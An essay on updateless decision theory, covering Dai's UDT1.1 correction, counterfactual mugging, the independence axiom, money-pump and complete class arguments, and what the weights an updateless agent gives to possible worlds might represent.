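Dai's 2009 algorithm optimises only the output for the input the agent has received. He had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample and a correction. The original algorithm is now called UDT1, or UDT1.0, and the corrected version UDT1.1.

The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple example of the problem. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

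Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks that its counterpart, the version that sees tails, will ask for $20 with probability s, regardless of the agent's answer. Asking for $20 is then worth 20s and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − s), so the agent asks for $10 if s is below 1/3. The counterpart reasons the same way and also asks for $10. Each has predicted the other correctly, and neither could do better by changing its answer alone, but both get half of what was available. UDT1.1 instead compares the four complete policies. Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and the two policies that answer differently on heads and tails are worth nothing.

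The junction test that Aumann and colleagues proposed for the driver has a similar weakness, as their example with three exits shows.

In Dai's own counterexample, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must break a symmetry. Each chooses A or B, and each wins $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 knows that it should choose A if copy 2 chooses B, but under UDT1, any reason for copy 1 to expect B from copy 2 is equally a reason for copy 2 to expect B from copy 1. Under UDT1.1, both copies consider the same four policies. Two of these win, "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" and the reverse. Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, makes both copies select the same policy, and each then makes the choice that the policy assigns to its number.

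In McAllister's notation, the correction replaces M(X, Y, E) with M(f, E), the probability of the joint history E if the agent implements the input-output mapping f. The agent finds the best mapping f* and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). McAllister points out that the search for f* does not depend on any input, so the agent needs to run it only once.

That single search can be enormous, because an agent with k actions available in each of n mental states has k^n deterministic policies. If it sees five coin tosses and makes a yes-or-no choice after each, it has 62 mental states and more than four quintillion policies. UDT1.1 is therefore better for defining the right answer than for finding it, unless the problem is small or has structure the agent can exploit.

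### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the case that most clearly separates UDT from its rivals. A being called Omega, which predicts people's decisions and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it landed the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed and Omega is asking for the money.

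In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100, and Omega asks for the money if the coin lands heads. The heads and tails worlds each have a weight of 1/2. In the heads world, the outcome depends on what the agent does when Omega asks. In the tails world, Omega doesn't ask, but the outcome depends on its prediction of what the agent would do if asked. The agent's choice and Omega's prediction therefore involve the same mental state, that of an agent who has learned that the coin landed heads, and one policy covers both.

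| Policy when asked | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent whose utility equals its balance should pay. AlephNeil explains this by replacing Omega with a second instance of the agent. If there is no difference in principle between an agent and a functionally identical automaton, the prediction in the tails world can count as another decision made in the same mental state. Counterfactual mugging then resembles the driver's problem because one choice takes effect in two places, although here the places are in different worlds.

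Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability a when the agent's policy is to pay and probability b when it is to refuse. The average balance is 50 + 5,000a for paying and 100 + 5,000b for refusing, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. If Omega is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, its accuracy only needs to exceed 50.5%.

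The argument against paying is that the coin has landed heads, the agent knows it, and handing over $100 will gain it nothing. Nesov also rules out several ways the payment could be profitable. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation for paying. It could not have signed a contract committing itself to pay, because it did not know about the game. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, and the agent can't justify paying by assuming that another version of itself is collecting $10,000.

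The two main rival theories both recommend refusing at this point. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good an outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken them. According to the LessWrong page, the theories differ on when an agent would commit to paying. An evidential agent would commit at any time before it learned the result of the toss, because it regards its decision as strong evidence about Omega's prediction. A causal agent would commit only before Omega had examined it, because after that its decision could no longer affect the prediction. Either agent might still pay after seeing heads if it thought it could be the simulated agent inside Omega's prediction, because its answer would then help determine whether the real agent gets $10,000.

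A common reply to the case against paying is that, before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, because that is worth $4,950 on average. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that someone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when the time comes, because being that sort of person means actually paying.

Critics can accept the first half of this reply and reject the second. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes two ways a plan can be rational. A plan is rationally *choosable* if someone who could settle on a plan in advance, and was sure to follow it, could rationally settle on that one. It is rationally *implementable* if the person could rationally do what it prescribes at each step. Someone who refuses Omega can say that paying is choosable but not implementable. For a UDT agent, a plan is choosable exactly when it is implementable,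 because the agent evaluates every choice from the standpoint it had at the start.

Another commenter tried to make paying seem natural. A lottery company comes to a man's house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which is worth $10,000. He is out, so his friend Bob buys one for him, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But others pointed out that the man has a continuing friendship with Bob and wants him to do the same again if the chance arises. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from a friend who was unlikely to repay him. These features, which Nesov deliberately excluded, may explain the intuition that one should repay Bob.

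Both sides agree that an agent that pays after heads is $100 poorer than one that refuses, and that an agent with a policy of paying does much better on average over the two worlds. They disagree about whether the tails world should still count once the agent knows that it is not actual. If its weight is only a probability, it is hard to see why that world should count, which is one reason some proponents interpret the weights differently.

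The best policy also depends on the prior probability of meeting other beings. A commenter called Caspian proposed one named No-mega, which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior weight of meeting No-mega and 1 − q the weight of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega gains $4,950(1 − q) on average and one of refusing gains $10,000q, so refusing is better if q is above about 33%.

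An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared and is asking for money. A UDT agent can't, because its policy still depends on how much weight it gave each being before it met either of them. Few people have a considered view about these weights, so in problems like this, the complaint that priors are arbitrary applies directly to what the agent should do.

### How ordinary updating reappears

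In most problems, UDT agrees with Bayes' rule, just as planning ahead and updating agreed about the bet on the two coins. A similar bet shows when the agreement fails. Suppose a crate of fruit is either fresh or spoiled, with a weight of 1/2 each, and a sensor reads it correctly 80% of the time. Buying the crate wins 1 if the fruit is fresh and loses 3 if it is spoiled.

The best policy is to buy only when the sensor reads "fresh", which has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.1. Buying after "spoiled" as well would change that by 0.1 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −1.1. A Bayesian who sees "fresh" raises the probability of fresh fruit to 0.8 and buys too.

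Dai notes that the UDT agent does not have to rescale any weights to get this answer. It can ignore programs that never call it with its current input and do not otherwise depend on its output.

As with the coins, the agreement requires that the choice after "fresh" affect only worlds in which the sensor reads "fresh". Suppose a rival buyer can predict the agent's behaviour and, whenever the sensor reads "spoiled", gives the agent 0.5 if it would have refused the crate after "fresh". The fruit and the sensor are unchanged, so a Bayesian who sees "fresh" still calculates a probability of 0.8 and buys. But the worlds in which the sensor reads "spoiled" have a total weight of 0.5, so the policy of refusing after "fresh" is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the policy of buying. Counterfactual mugging violates the condition in the same way, because the choice after heads affects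 the tails world.

Computing the policy step by step still works for the absent-minded driver. His trouble comes from dividing his probability between the junctions, not from updating on having reached one.

An agent that makes several decisions can also use ordinary updating in many cases. AlephNeil considers games that contain only the agent's choices and chance events, with nobody predicting the agent. If the game is sure to end and the agent never forgets anything, the agent can work backwards from the last decision, updating at each step. If its utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move, it can solve the decision in each mental state separately.

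Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to illustrate how updateless decision theory recovers Bayesian reasoning. The balls come out one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. A prediction of 1/2 therefore always scores −1, while a confident prediction scores close to 0 if it is right and far below −1 if it is wrong.

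The world program takes a number that determines the order of the balls, and the agent wants the highest average score over all 10! orders. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far, so a policy is a function from such lists to predictions. The best policy gives the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is the Bayesian answer. This prediction starts at 1/2 and falls to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

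The agent could find this policy without using Bayes' rule. Dai suggests generating random functions from lists to predictions, calculating each one's average score and keeping the best. The optimal policy scores about −7.98 on every order, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and always said 1/2 would score −10. The prior over orders never changes, and evidence affects the agent's predictions only through the policy.

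### Mathematical intuition and the description of the problem

To complete step 4, the agent has to know what would happen in each world under each policy. This is easy with an urn, but in counterfactual mugging the agent has to work out how the output of Omega's prediction code would vary with the agent's own decision. Dai assigns this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which forms beliefs about the consequences of each choice. He leaves open how the subroutine would work, and he calls the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder.

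Part of the difficulty is that the agent is itself a program. If it is deterministic, it returns one particular output on a given input, and to suppose that it returns a different one is to suppose something mathematically impossible. The agent does not know its output until it has finished deciding, so it needs probabilities for mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, including facts about its own behaviour. Uncertainty about such facts is called *logical uncertainty*. The LessWrong page on UDT says that a full formalisation needs a robust theory of logical uncertainty, and that nobody has yet produced such a theory.

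The agent's choices depend heavily on the missing part. In the coordination problem with A and B, even UDT1 succeeds if we stipulate that copy 1 expects copy 2 to say B and copy 2 expects copy 1 to say A. But suitable stipulations can make the agent do anything, including the worst possible thing. UDT's successes in simple problems therefore depend on intuitions that seem obvious to whoever is describing the problem.

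Step 2 also leaves room for judgement. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction varies with the agent's policy. Someone who thinks the prediction is already fixed, whatever the agent now does, would write it as a constant, and refusing to pay would then be the best policy. The procedure finds the best policy for a given description of the worlds but doesn't establish which description is right.

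The same issue arises in the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Although smokers get cancer more often, AlephNeil treats the lesion as a chance event unconnected to the agent's choice, unlike Omega's prediction, and concludes that a UDT agent would smoke. He argues that the lesion could influence the decision only by partly writing the agent's program, whereas UDT assumes that the agent controls its whole program. One commenter said that reframing the problem to get the correct answer seemed like cheating. AlephNeil's assumption is defensible, but he makes it when describing the problem, before the calculation starts.

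### One player or several

The procedure adds up results for one agent with one set of weights and utilities. Vladimir Slepnev has modelled it as a one-player game, represented as a tree with chance events, decision points and final payoffs. The game's solution is the planning-optimal policy, randomised if necessary.

This model covers the absent-minded driver directly. It also covers Dai's problem with A and B, if one treats the two copies as a single player who decides twice with different information. Counterfactual mugging fits if the tree includes a decision point for Omega's simulation of the player. But the model leaves out logical uncertainty. If Omega used the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, an agent with enough time could calculate the digit, and the tree would not show whether the agent should use the result.

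Several people can sometimes share one policy. In *UDT as a Nash equilibrium*, Slepnev observes that when all players in a game have the same utility function, they all get their highest expected utility by following UDT, and nobody can gain by deviating. He regards ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to one player with perfect recall.

Dai had found the limits of this idea seven years before he proposed UDT. In *SSA and game theory*, a message to an email list, Dai (2002) imagines two copies of a person. Each chooses between two options without knowing which copy he is. If both choose option 1, the person wins a good television and a stereo. If both choose option 2, he wins the good television and a worse one. He likes even the worse television more than the stereo, so a copy that considers only the prize from its own choice prefers option 2. But he would rather have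 one television and a stereo than two televisions, so option 1 is better for him overall. The copies have the same preferences, and they reach the right answer by thinking of themselves as both copies at once.

Dai then changes the game to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who have forgotten who they are. Each serves one year if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, he serves three months and the other serves ten years. A player who thinks of himself as both people cooperates. But if he cares only about his own sentence, whoever he turns out to be, and expects the other to cooperate, defecting shortens it from a year to three months. Dai concludes that treating oneself as both players does not work in general when their utility functions differ, and that such cases need game theory.

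To apply UDT, one therefore has to know which agents can share a policy. In an exchange with Chris Leong, Slepnev proposed that two agents belong to the same *reference class* if their utility functions are perfectly cooperative or if they have a common ancestor, meaning an earlier agent from which both developed. The agent that sees heads and the one that would have seen tails share an ancestor, the agent before the toss. Under this rule, if A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A also belongs with C.

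Leong objected that this rule is too sensitive to remote possibilities. A real agent gives at least a tiny weight to many strange hypotheses. One of them could link two otherwise unrelated agents, and another could break a link that the argument for paying Omega depends on. For example, if the agent came into existence by chance a moment ago, with a false memory of meeting Omega, it would share no ancestor with anyone who really saw the coin.

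Slepnev answered that the common ancestor has to be certain. He admitted that this makes the rule discontinuous, since an ancestor with a probability of 99% would not count, but he thought it worked well for simplified problems. He compared it with standard expected utility theory, which relies on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a preference between two options should stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds. Absent-mindedness violates the axiom, so even a tiny chance of it takes a problem outside the standard theory. Slepnev said that even a tiny chance of a second reference class similarly takes a problem outside UDT and into game theory.

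Leong replied that the standard theory at least has stated limits, whereas he had not seen anyone state UDT's before this exchange. His complaint seems fair. Nobody outside a thought experiment can be certain of sharing an ancestor with every other agent whose choices matter, so under Slepnev's rule UDT strictly applies only to idealised versions of the problems real agents face.

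## Whether such an agent needs weights on worlds at all

Computing an updateless policy starts by giving each possible world a weight, but nothing so far has established that an agent must have such weights. Bayesians offer several arguments that a rational agent needs them. Most were designed for agents that make each choice once and whose choice in one world has no effect on another. Neither the driver nor the agent facing Omega fits this description, so some of the arguments may not apply to them. Whether they do depends largely on the independence axiom, which Slepnev mentioned in his exchange with Leong.

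### What the independence axiom does

The axiom applies to prospects, which are outcomes or gambles over outcomes. For any prospects A, B and C and any probability p above zero, an agent should prefer A to B if and only if it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". For example, someone who prefers a concert ticket to a dinner should also prefer a coin toss between the ticket and an umbrella to a coin toss between the dinner and the umbrella, because the chance of getting the umbrella is the same in both.

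An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the independence axiom. The two gambles are worth p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) and p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C), and the second term cancels when they are compared. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the converse, that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence and three other axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Without independence, an agent can still rank every gamble, but its ranking need not match the expected value of any utility function.

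Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, so their theorem yields only utilities. According to *consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025), the later axioms of Leonard Savage, and of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, also yield a subjective belief about which state of the world is actual. That belief would serve as a prior.

The axiom allows an agent to work out how good a choice is in each world separately and then add up the results. This seems reasonable if only one of the worlds is actual.

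### The vaccine game

Two months before he described UDT, Dai argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that this justification fails if p is the probability of being at a particular place within a world. Events at two places in the same world can both happen, and they can interact. They may interact physically, as when the driver's exit at the first junction keeps him from reaching the second, or through the agent's preferences, which Dai illustrated with a game.

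Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does.

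| Both copies press | Vaccines received | Chance that at least one copy is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and A | 1/2 |
| B | B and B | 1/2 |
| C | A and B | 1 |

Button C is the best choice because it doubles the chance of success compared with A. But suppose you evaluate the buttons by what they do for you, giving probability 1/2 to being the original. Button A then means "I get vaccine A", and button C means "I get vaccine A with probability 1/2, otherwise vaccine B". The two vaccines are equally good, and by independence a mixture of two equally good prospects is exactly as good as either, so C should be no better than A.

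Dai also showed the violation by substituting directly into the axiom. Independence requires that "both get A" be better than "the original gets B and the clone gets A" if and only if "the original gets A and the clone gets B" is better than "both get B". The first comparison is false and the second is true.

The description "I get A with probability 1/2, otherwise B" leaves out how your vaccine relates to your copy's. If button C were missing and each of you tossed your own coin to choose between A and B, you would get different vaccines half the time and the chance of success would be 3/4. If you both followed a coin tossed before the copying, your vaccines would always match and the chance would be 1/2. So the same local gamble can come with a success probability of 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and no utility for "I get vaccine A" can account for that.

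The alternative is to describe consequences globally, so that pressing A means "both of us get vaccine A". This gives the right answer, but each button then has the same consequences whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original has no role in the decision. Dai concluded that such probabilities would need a practical meaning in some extended decision theory, and that until they had one, it was not completely clear what people were disagreeing about.

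Years later, in reply to a reader of the post, Dai doubted that the vaccine game counts against the independence axiom. He thought he had been assuming causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its own button does. If pressing C is instead good evidence that the other copy will press C too, the result is an even chance of "I get A and the other gets B" or the reverse. That is not a mixture of "we both get A" and "we both get B", so an agent can prefer it without violating the axiom. He suggested that the part of his argument about physical interaction might still work.

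The same answer seems to work for the driver, however. He does better by randomising afresh at each junction than by always exiting or always driving on. Randomising sometimes gets him home, which the other two policies never do, so its results can't be a mixture of theirs. Preferring it therefore doesn't seem to violate the rule that an expected utility maximiser never prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients.

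### Interactions between worlds

Vladimir Nesov replied to Dai's original post that independence can fail for any kind of uncertainty, not just uncertainty about location. He regarded it as an approximation that breaks down once agents can reason well enough about worlds that are not actual.

In his example, two equally likely worlds branch from a common past, and a different agent develops in each. Each agent can produce some of what it values or a larger amount of what the other agent values. Suppose these amounts are 1 and 3. If each agent serves its own values, the expected amount produced for each set of values, judged before the branching, is 0.5. If each serves the other's values, it is 1.5. So the right choice for one agent depends on what the other would have done in a world that did not come about.

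One reader objected that an agent's values cannot benefit from events in a world where the agent does not exist. Nesov answered that people care about what happens after they die. Another reader called the example a prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in different worlds, and complained that Nesov gave no mechanism to make them cooperate. The lack of a mechanism is a serious problem for two unrelated agents, but less serious for a single agent that might see heads or tails, because one policy covers both cases.

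Nesov's remedy, which Dai took up when he wrote his post on UDT, was to choose among whole strategies rather than individual actions.

### Whether updateless decision theory keeps the axiom

The question came up again in the comments on the essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026). The essay compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before discovering consistent geometries without it. It recommends giving up the axiom, and expected utility with it, and cites research on updateless agents as support.

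Dai commented that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom, and pointed to his 2009 post and Nesov's reply. Another commenter doubted that UDT violates the axiom at all. They argued that a UDT agent's separate actions can look like violations, but that its choice of policy satisfies the axiom because the agent still has a numerical utility function.

Both claims hold for counterfactual mugging because they apply the independence axiom to different objects. After heads, keeping $100 is better than handing it over. If we treat what happens after tails as the same whether the agent plans to pay or refuse, independence implies that the agent should also prefer the plan of refusing. A UDT agent pays, so it seems to violate independence when the axiom is applied to single actions.

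The agent is choosing between two policies. One gives an even chance of $0 or $10,100, and the other gives a certain $100. The policies have different outcomes after tails, so they share no prospect that the agent could ignore. An agent that ranks all such gambles by their average payoff satisfies independence and still pays.

The essay's author accepted that a UDT agent's preferences over policies could satisfy the independence axiom, but replied that the essay was about the usual practice of applying it to individual gambles and choices. The author suspected that one can always find some higher level at which independence holds, and questioned whether finding it is useful. That may be a fair complaint about how economists use the axiom. But a UDT agent chooses between policies, so its preferences over policies are what matter for deciding whether it needs weights.

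UDT's proponents have formalised it using expected utility, although Dai said in 2026 that, as far as he knew, the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics was still an open problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also assumes expected utility maximisation in its study of several versions of the theory.

### Arguments from exploitation

A UDT agent can satisfy independence over policies, but that doesn't show that it must. The agent described earlier wants a symphony to survive in at least one of two worlds. Suppose a coin toss separates the worlds, and the agent owns the only manuscript but also wants money, though much less. A buyer who intends to burn the manuscript offers $10 for it. The agent would rather sell after tails if it will keep the manuscript after heads, but would rather keep it after tails if it will lose it after heads. Its preference about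 one world depends on what happens in the other, which violates independence even for whole policies.

The usual argument against such preferences is that somebody could exploit an agent that has them with a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off than if it had refused them all. Suppose the agent plans to keep the manuscript however the coin lands. Before the toss, it pays $1 to switch to selling the manuscript if the coin lands tails. The coin lands tails. If the agent now considers only what can still happen, it sees that the symphony is about to disappear and pays another $1 to cancel the sale. It has spent $2 and is back to its original plan.

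The economist Peter Hammond gave a general argument of this kind in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), using decision trees that contain both choices and chance events. *On The Independence Axiom* summarises him as deriving independence from two requirements: the agent follows through on its plans, and each choice depends only on what is still possible when the agent makes it. The money pump relies on the second requirement, which a UDT agent does not accept. An agent that keeps to its plan refuses the second trade and loses nothing by refusing.

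Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects this defence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on the essay, summarised the objection as a dilemma. An agent that sticks to its plan must either act against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or change those preferences, which does not defend the original ones.

A UDT agent does not seem to face this dilemma, because after tails it ranks whole policies as it did before the toss. The objection that it is absurd to let a symphony burn because it survives in a world that isn't actual is the same as the objection to paying Omega. It assumes that the agent should disregard worlds its observations have ruled out. The researcher Scott Garrabrant said in a 2022 comment, which the essay discusses, that every argument for utility he knew of makes this assumption. If he is right, none of those arguments can show that an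 updateless agent needs weights.

The Dutch book argument is another standard case for having probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem behind it. If someone's betting odds violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a loss to one side. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 on tails, is sure to lose 20 cents.

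This argument still works for bets that an agent places once, before it enters any mental state that can repeat. After that it becomes more complicated, because the driver who bet on a safe harbour needed different odds in the bar and at the junctions. The argument also concerns only betting. The researcher Abram Demski objects that belief is not the same as willingness to bet, and that how an agent would act in hypothetical bets gives it no purely practical reason to change its actual decisions.

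### Weights from undominated policies

Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) defends a different argument, based on the complete class theorems in statistics. It requires only that the agent reject policies that are needlessly bad. The agent doesn't have to update, bet or assign probabilities to locations, which makes this the most promising of these arguments for an agent that chooses one policy in advance.

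One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. An agent has no reason to choose a dominated policy. The theorem shows that, under a certain condition, every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of its results across worlds, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. An agent that avoids dominated policies therefore acts as if it had a prior.

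Demski explains the condition with two worlds and a few possible actions. If we write each action's value in the first world followed by its value in the second, the actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1).

None of these dominates any other, but (2, 2) is not the best choice under any prior. Any weights that sum to 1 give it a value of 2, while the values of the other two add up to 11, so at least one of them is worth 5.5 or more. So the theorem would be false if the agent could choose only among these three actions. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the second and third actions, it can expect 5.5 in each world, which dominates (2, 2). By varying the bias of the coin, it can reach any point on the line between (1, 10) and (10, 1).

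The condition is that the achievable results form a *convex* set, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points contains only achievable points. Suppose we plot the result in world 1 horizontally and the result in world 2 vertically, and mark an undominated point. The points that dominate it are directly above it, directly to its right, or both higher and further right. They fill a quarter of the plane, and none of them is achievable.

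A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. Here the line passes through the marked point, with the better region on one side and every achievable point on the other side or on the line itself. Its equation is w₁x + w₂y = k, where x and y are the results in the two worlds and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The weights can't be negative, because the better region extends indefinitely upwards and to the right. No achievable point makes w₁x + w₂y greater than k, so the marked policy maximizes this weighted sum. With more than two worlds, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

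The slope of the line is the rate at which the agent trades results in one world for results in the other. At (5.5, 5.5), the only suitable line is the one through (1, 10) and (10, 1), so the weights must be equal. At the corner (10, 1), many lines are suitable, and any weight from 1/2 to 1 on the first world makes that action best, so an agent's choice may reveal very little about its weights.

Some weights may also have to be zero. A commenter, Jessicata, gave the example of a forecaster who states a probability of heads and receives a penalty equal to the square of the error. Always stating 0 is undominated, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But it is the best forecast only if heads has zero weight, since even a tiny weight on heads would justify a forecast above 0. Demski accepted the correction. He had also limited the argument to finitely many worlds and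 actions, and he says the case for Bayesian priors is weaker without this limit. The limit is significant for UDT because its worlds can include indefinitely many programs.

Jessicata's other, more fundamental criticism is that the theorem shows that some weights *rationalise* an undominated choice, not that the agent used weights to make it. Demski largely agreed, and his later post *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives the example of an agent that divides its prior into hypotheses, works out how much each policy would gain under each hypothesis compared with ordinary updating, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains.

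For example, suppose there are two hypotheses, ordinary updating gains nothing under either, and the agent can mix policies worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest product is at (0.5, 0.5), and equal weights rationalise it. If the first policy is worth (10, 0) instead, the largest product is at (5, 0.5), and the weights that rationalise it are 1/11 and 10/11. The weights changed because the options changed, so they cannot be a prior the agent held before it knew its options.

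The theorem also doesn't require the weights to be probabilities. Demski observes that the proof also works if the two axes represent two people instead of two worlds. It then shows that if a collective choice can't be changed to benefit one person without harming the other, it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, much as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The weights in this sum don't represent the probability that each person exists.

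*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) criticises complete class arguments for assuming a utility function, and instead derives expected utility from two conditions. The agent's behaviour must depend only on the gambles available to it, and when it can choose a successor, it must choose one that would get the same results as the agent itself would. The proof also separates two convex sets with a plane. It takes the probabilities in each gamble as given, so it yields utilities but not weights on worlds. Like Demski's argument, it assumes that an agent that randomises between two actions gets a weighted average of their results.

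### When randomising does not average results

That assumption can fail for an agent that returns to the same mental state. For example, an experimenter might wake an agent twice, erasing its memory in between, and have it press a left or a right button each time. The agent's payoff is 1 if it presses left both times in world 1 or right both times in world 2, and 0 otherwise.

The agent is in the same mental state at both wakings, so a policy is a single probability p of pressing left, applied independently each time. The expected results are p² in world 1 and (1 − p)² in world 2. At p = 1/2, the agent expects 1/4 in each world. No other value of p dominates this, because raising p makes world 2 worse and lowering it makes world 1 worse.

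But no weights make p = 1/2 the best policy. If world 1 has weight w and world 2 has weight 1 − w, always pressing left is worth w and always pressing right is worth 1 − w. The larger of these is at least 1/2, while p = 1/2 is worth 1/4 whatever w is. With equal weights, p = 1/2 is the worst available policy.

The problem is that the set of achievable results is not convex. As p varies, the results trace a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that sags towards (0, 0), but a convex set would also include the straight line between those endpoints. No straight line through (1/4, 1/4) has all the achievable points on one side and all the points better than (1/4, 1/4) on the other.

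Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the first waking and leaves it where the agent will see it both times. The agent can then press left at both wakings if the coin shows heads and right at both if it shows tails.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Separate toss at each waking | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
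| One toss, seen at both wakings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The shared coin gives the agent twice as much in each world as the separate tosses do, so p = 1/2 is now dominated. With coins of every bias, the agent can mix any two policies in any proportion. The set of achievable results is then convex, so the theorem holds again.

A forgetful agent can still use a shared coin. It could mark the result on its hand before the experiment begins, then read the mark at both wakings without learning which waking it is. An agent that is about to be copied could toss a coin beforehand, and both copies would remember how it landed. The argument for weights therefore requires only a modest ability, though some agents in these problems lack it. If an agent without a shared coin chooses p = 1/2 to secure some chance of payment in each world, the complete class argument can't be used to show that the choice is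 a mistake.

Much the same difficulty arises without absent-mindedness, for two copies that know their numbers but cannot share a coin. If one presses left with probability p and the other with probability q, the results are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). As before, setting both probabilities to 1/2 is undominated, but no weights make it best.

The argument also needs probabilities for the coin, which is awkward if its purpose is to explain why an agent should have probabilities. Demski sketches a way to avoid this by splitting each world into smaller worlds where the coin lands differently. He argues that independence then follows from avoiding dominated policies, so nobody has to assume it. In problems with repeated mental states, the smaller worlds would also have to specify whether the agent sees one coin throughout or a new one each time, because this changes the result from 1/2 to 1/4 in the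 two-waking problem.

### Utility without weights

In a comment on Demski's post, Slepnev proposed dropping the weights. His agents have no probabilities over worlds, only a utility function over *combined outcomes*, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. An agent chooses the policy that leads to the combined outcome it likes best. Dai's original algorithm already allowed for this, because its utility function was over joint histories.

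Such an agent can prefer p = 1/2 in the two-waking problem. Suppose that it assigns utility 1 to being paid in both worlds and 0 to everything else, and that the tosses in one world are independent of those in the other. A policy's expected utility is then p²(1 − p)², which is greatest at p = 1/2. This calculation uses probabilities for the tosses but no weights on the worlds.

Slepnev called this a simpler way to think and suggested that Demski was overestimating the usefulness of probabilities. It is more general, but the agent can no longer assess one world at a time. Nesov had described the difference in 2009 using two players with three options each. If we can assess the players separately, we need to consider only six possibilities, but if the value of one player's choice depends on the other's, we need to consider all nine combinations.

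The gap grows quickly with the number of worlds. With 20 worlds and three possible outcomes in each, a weighted sum needs 20 weights and 60 utilities, while a utility function over combined outcomes may need a separate number for each of about 3.5 billion combinations. Ordinary learning is also harder without weights. An agent with weights can ignore any world that its present choice doesn't affect, but the symphony's owner can't decide whether to sell after tails without knowing what it would have done after heads.

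Slepnev's version also rules out very little. If every policy leads to a different combined outcome, then any policy is best for some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to that policy's combined outcome and 0 to the rest. Requiring utility to rise whenever one world improves and the others stay the same would exclude dominated policies but still allow every undominated one.

Weights also reappear when agents merge. Slepnev notes that if two agents with utility functions U and V merge without missing any opportunity to benefit both, the merged agent must behave as if it maximised aU + bV for some numbers a and b. These numbers weight the two agents' preferences rather than worlds, and he says the theory doesn't help in choosing them.

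## Reading the weights as belief, as degree of reality or as care

The argument from undominated policies shows that an agent can often act as if it had weights on worlds, but its geometry is the same whatever the weights measure. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four answers to what they might measure, all of which he had considered or held at some point, and the difficulties he found in each.

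| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
| All of them | Belief that I am in this world | Before any observation nothing favours one world over another, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
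| All of them | How much I care about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, though perhaps values are allowed to be arbitrary |

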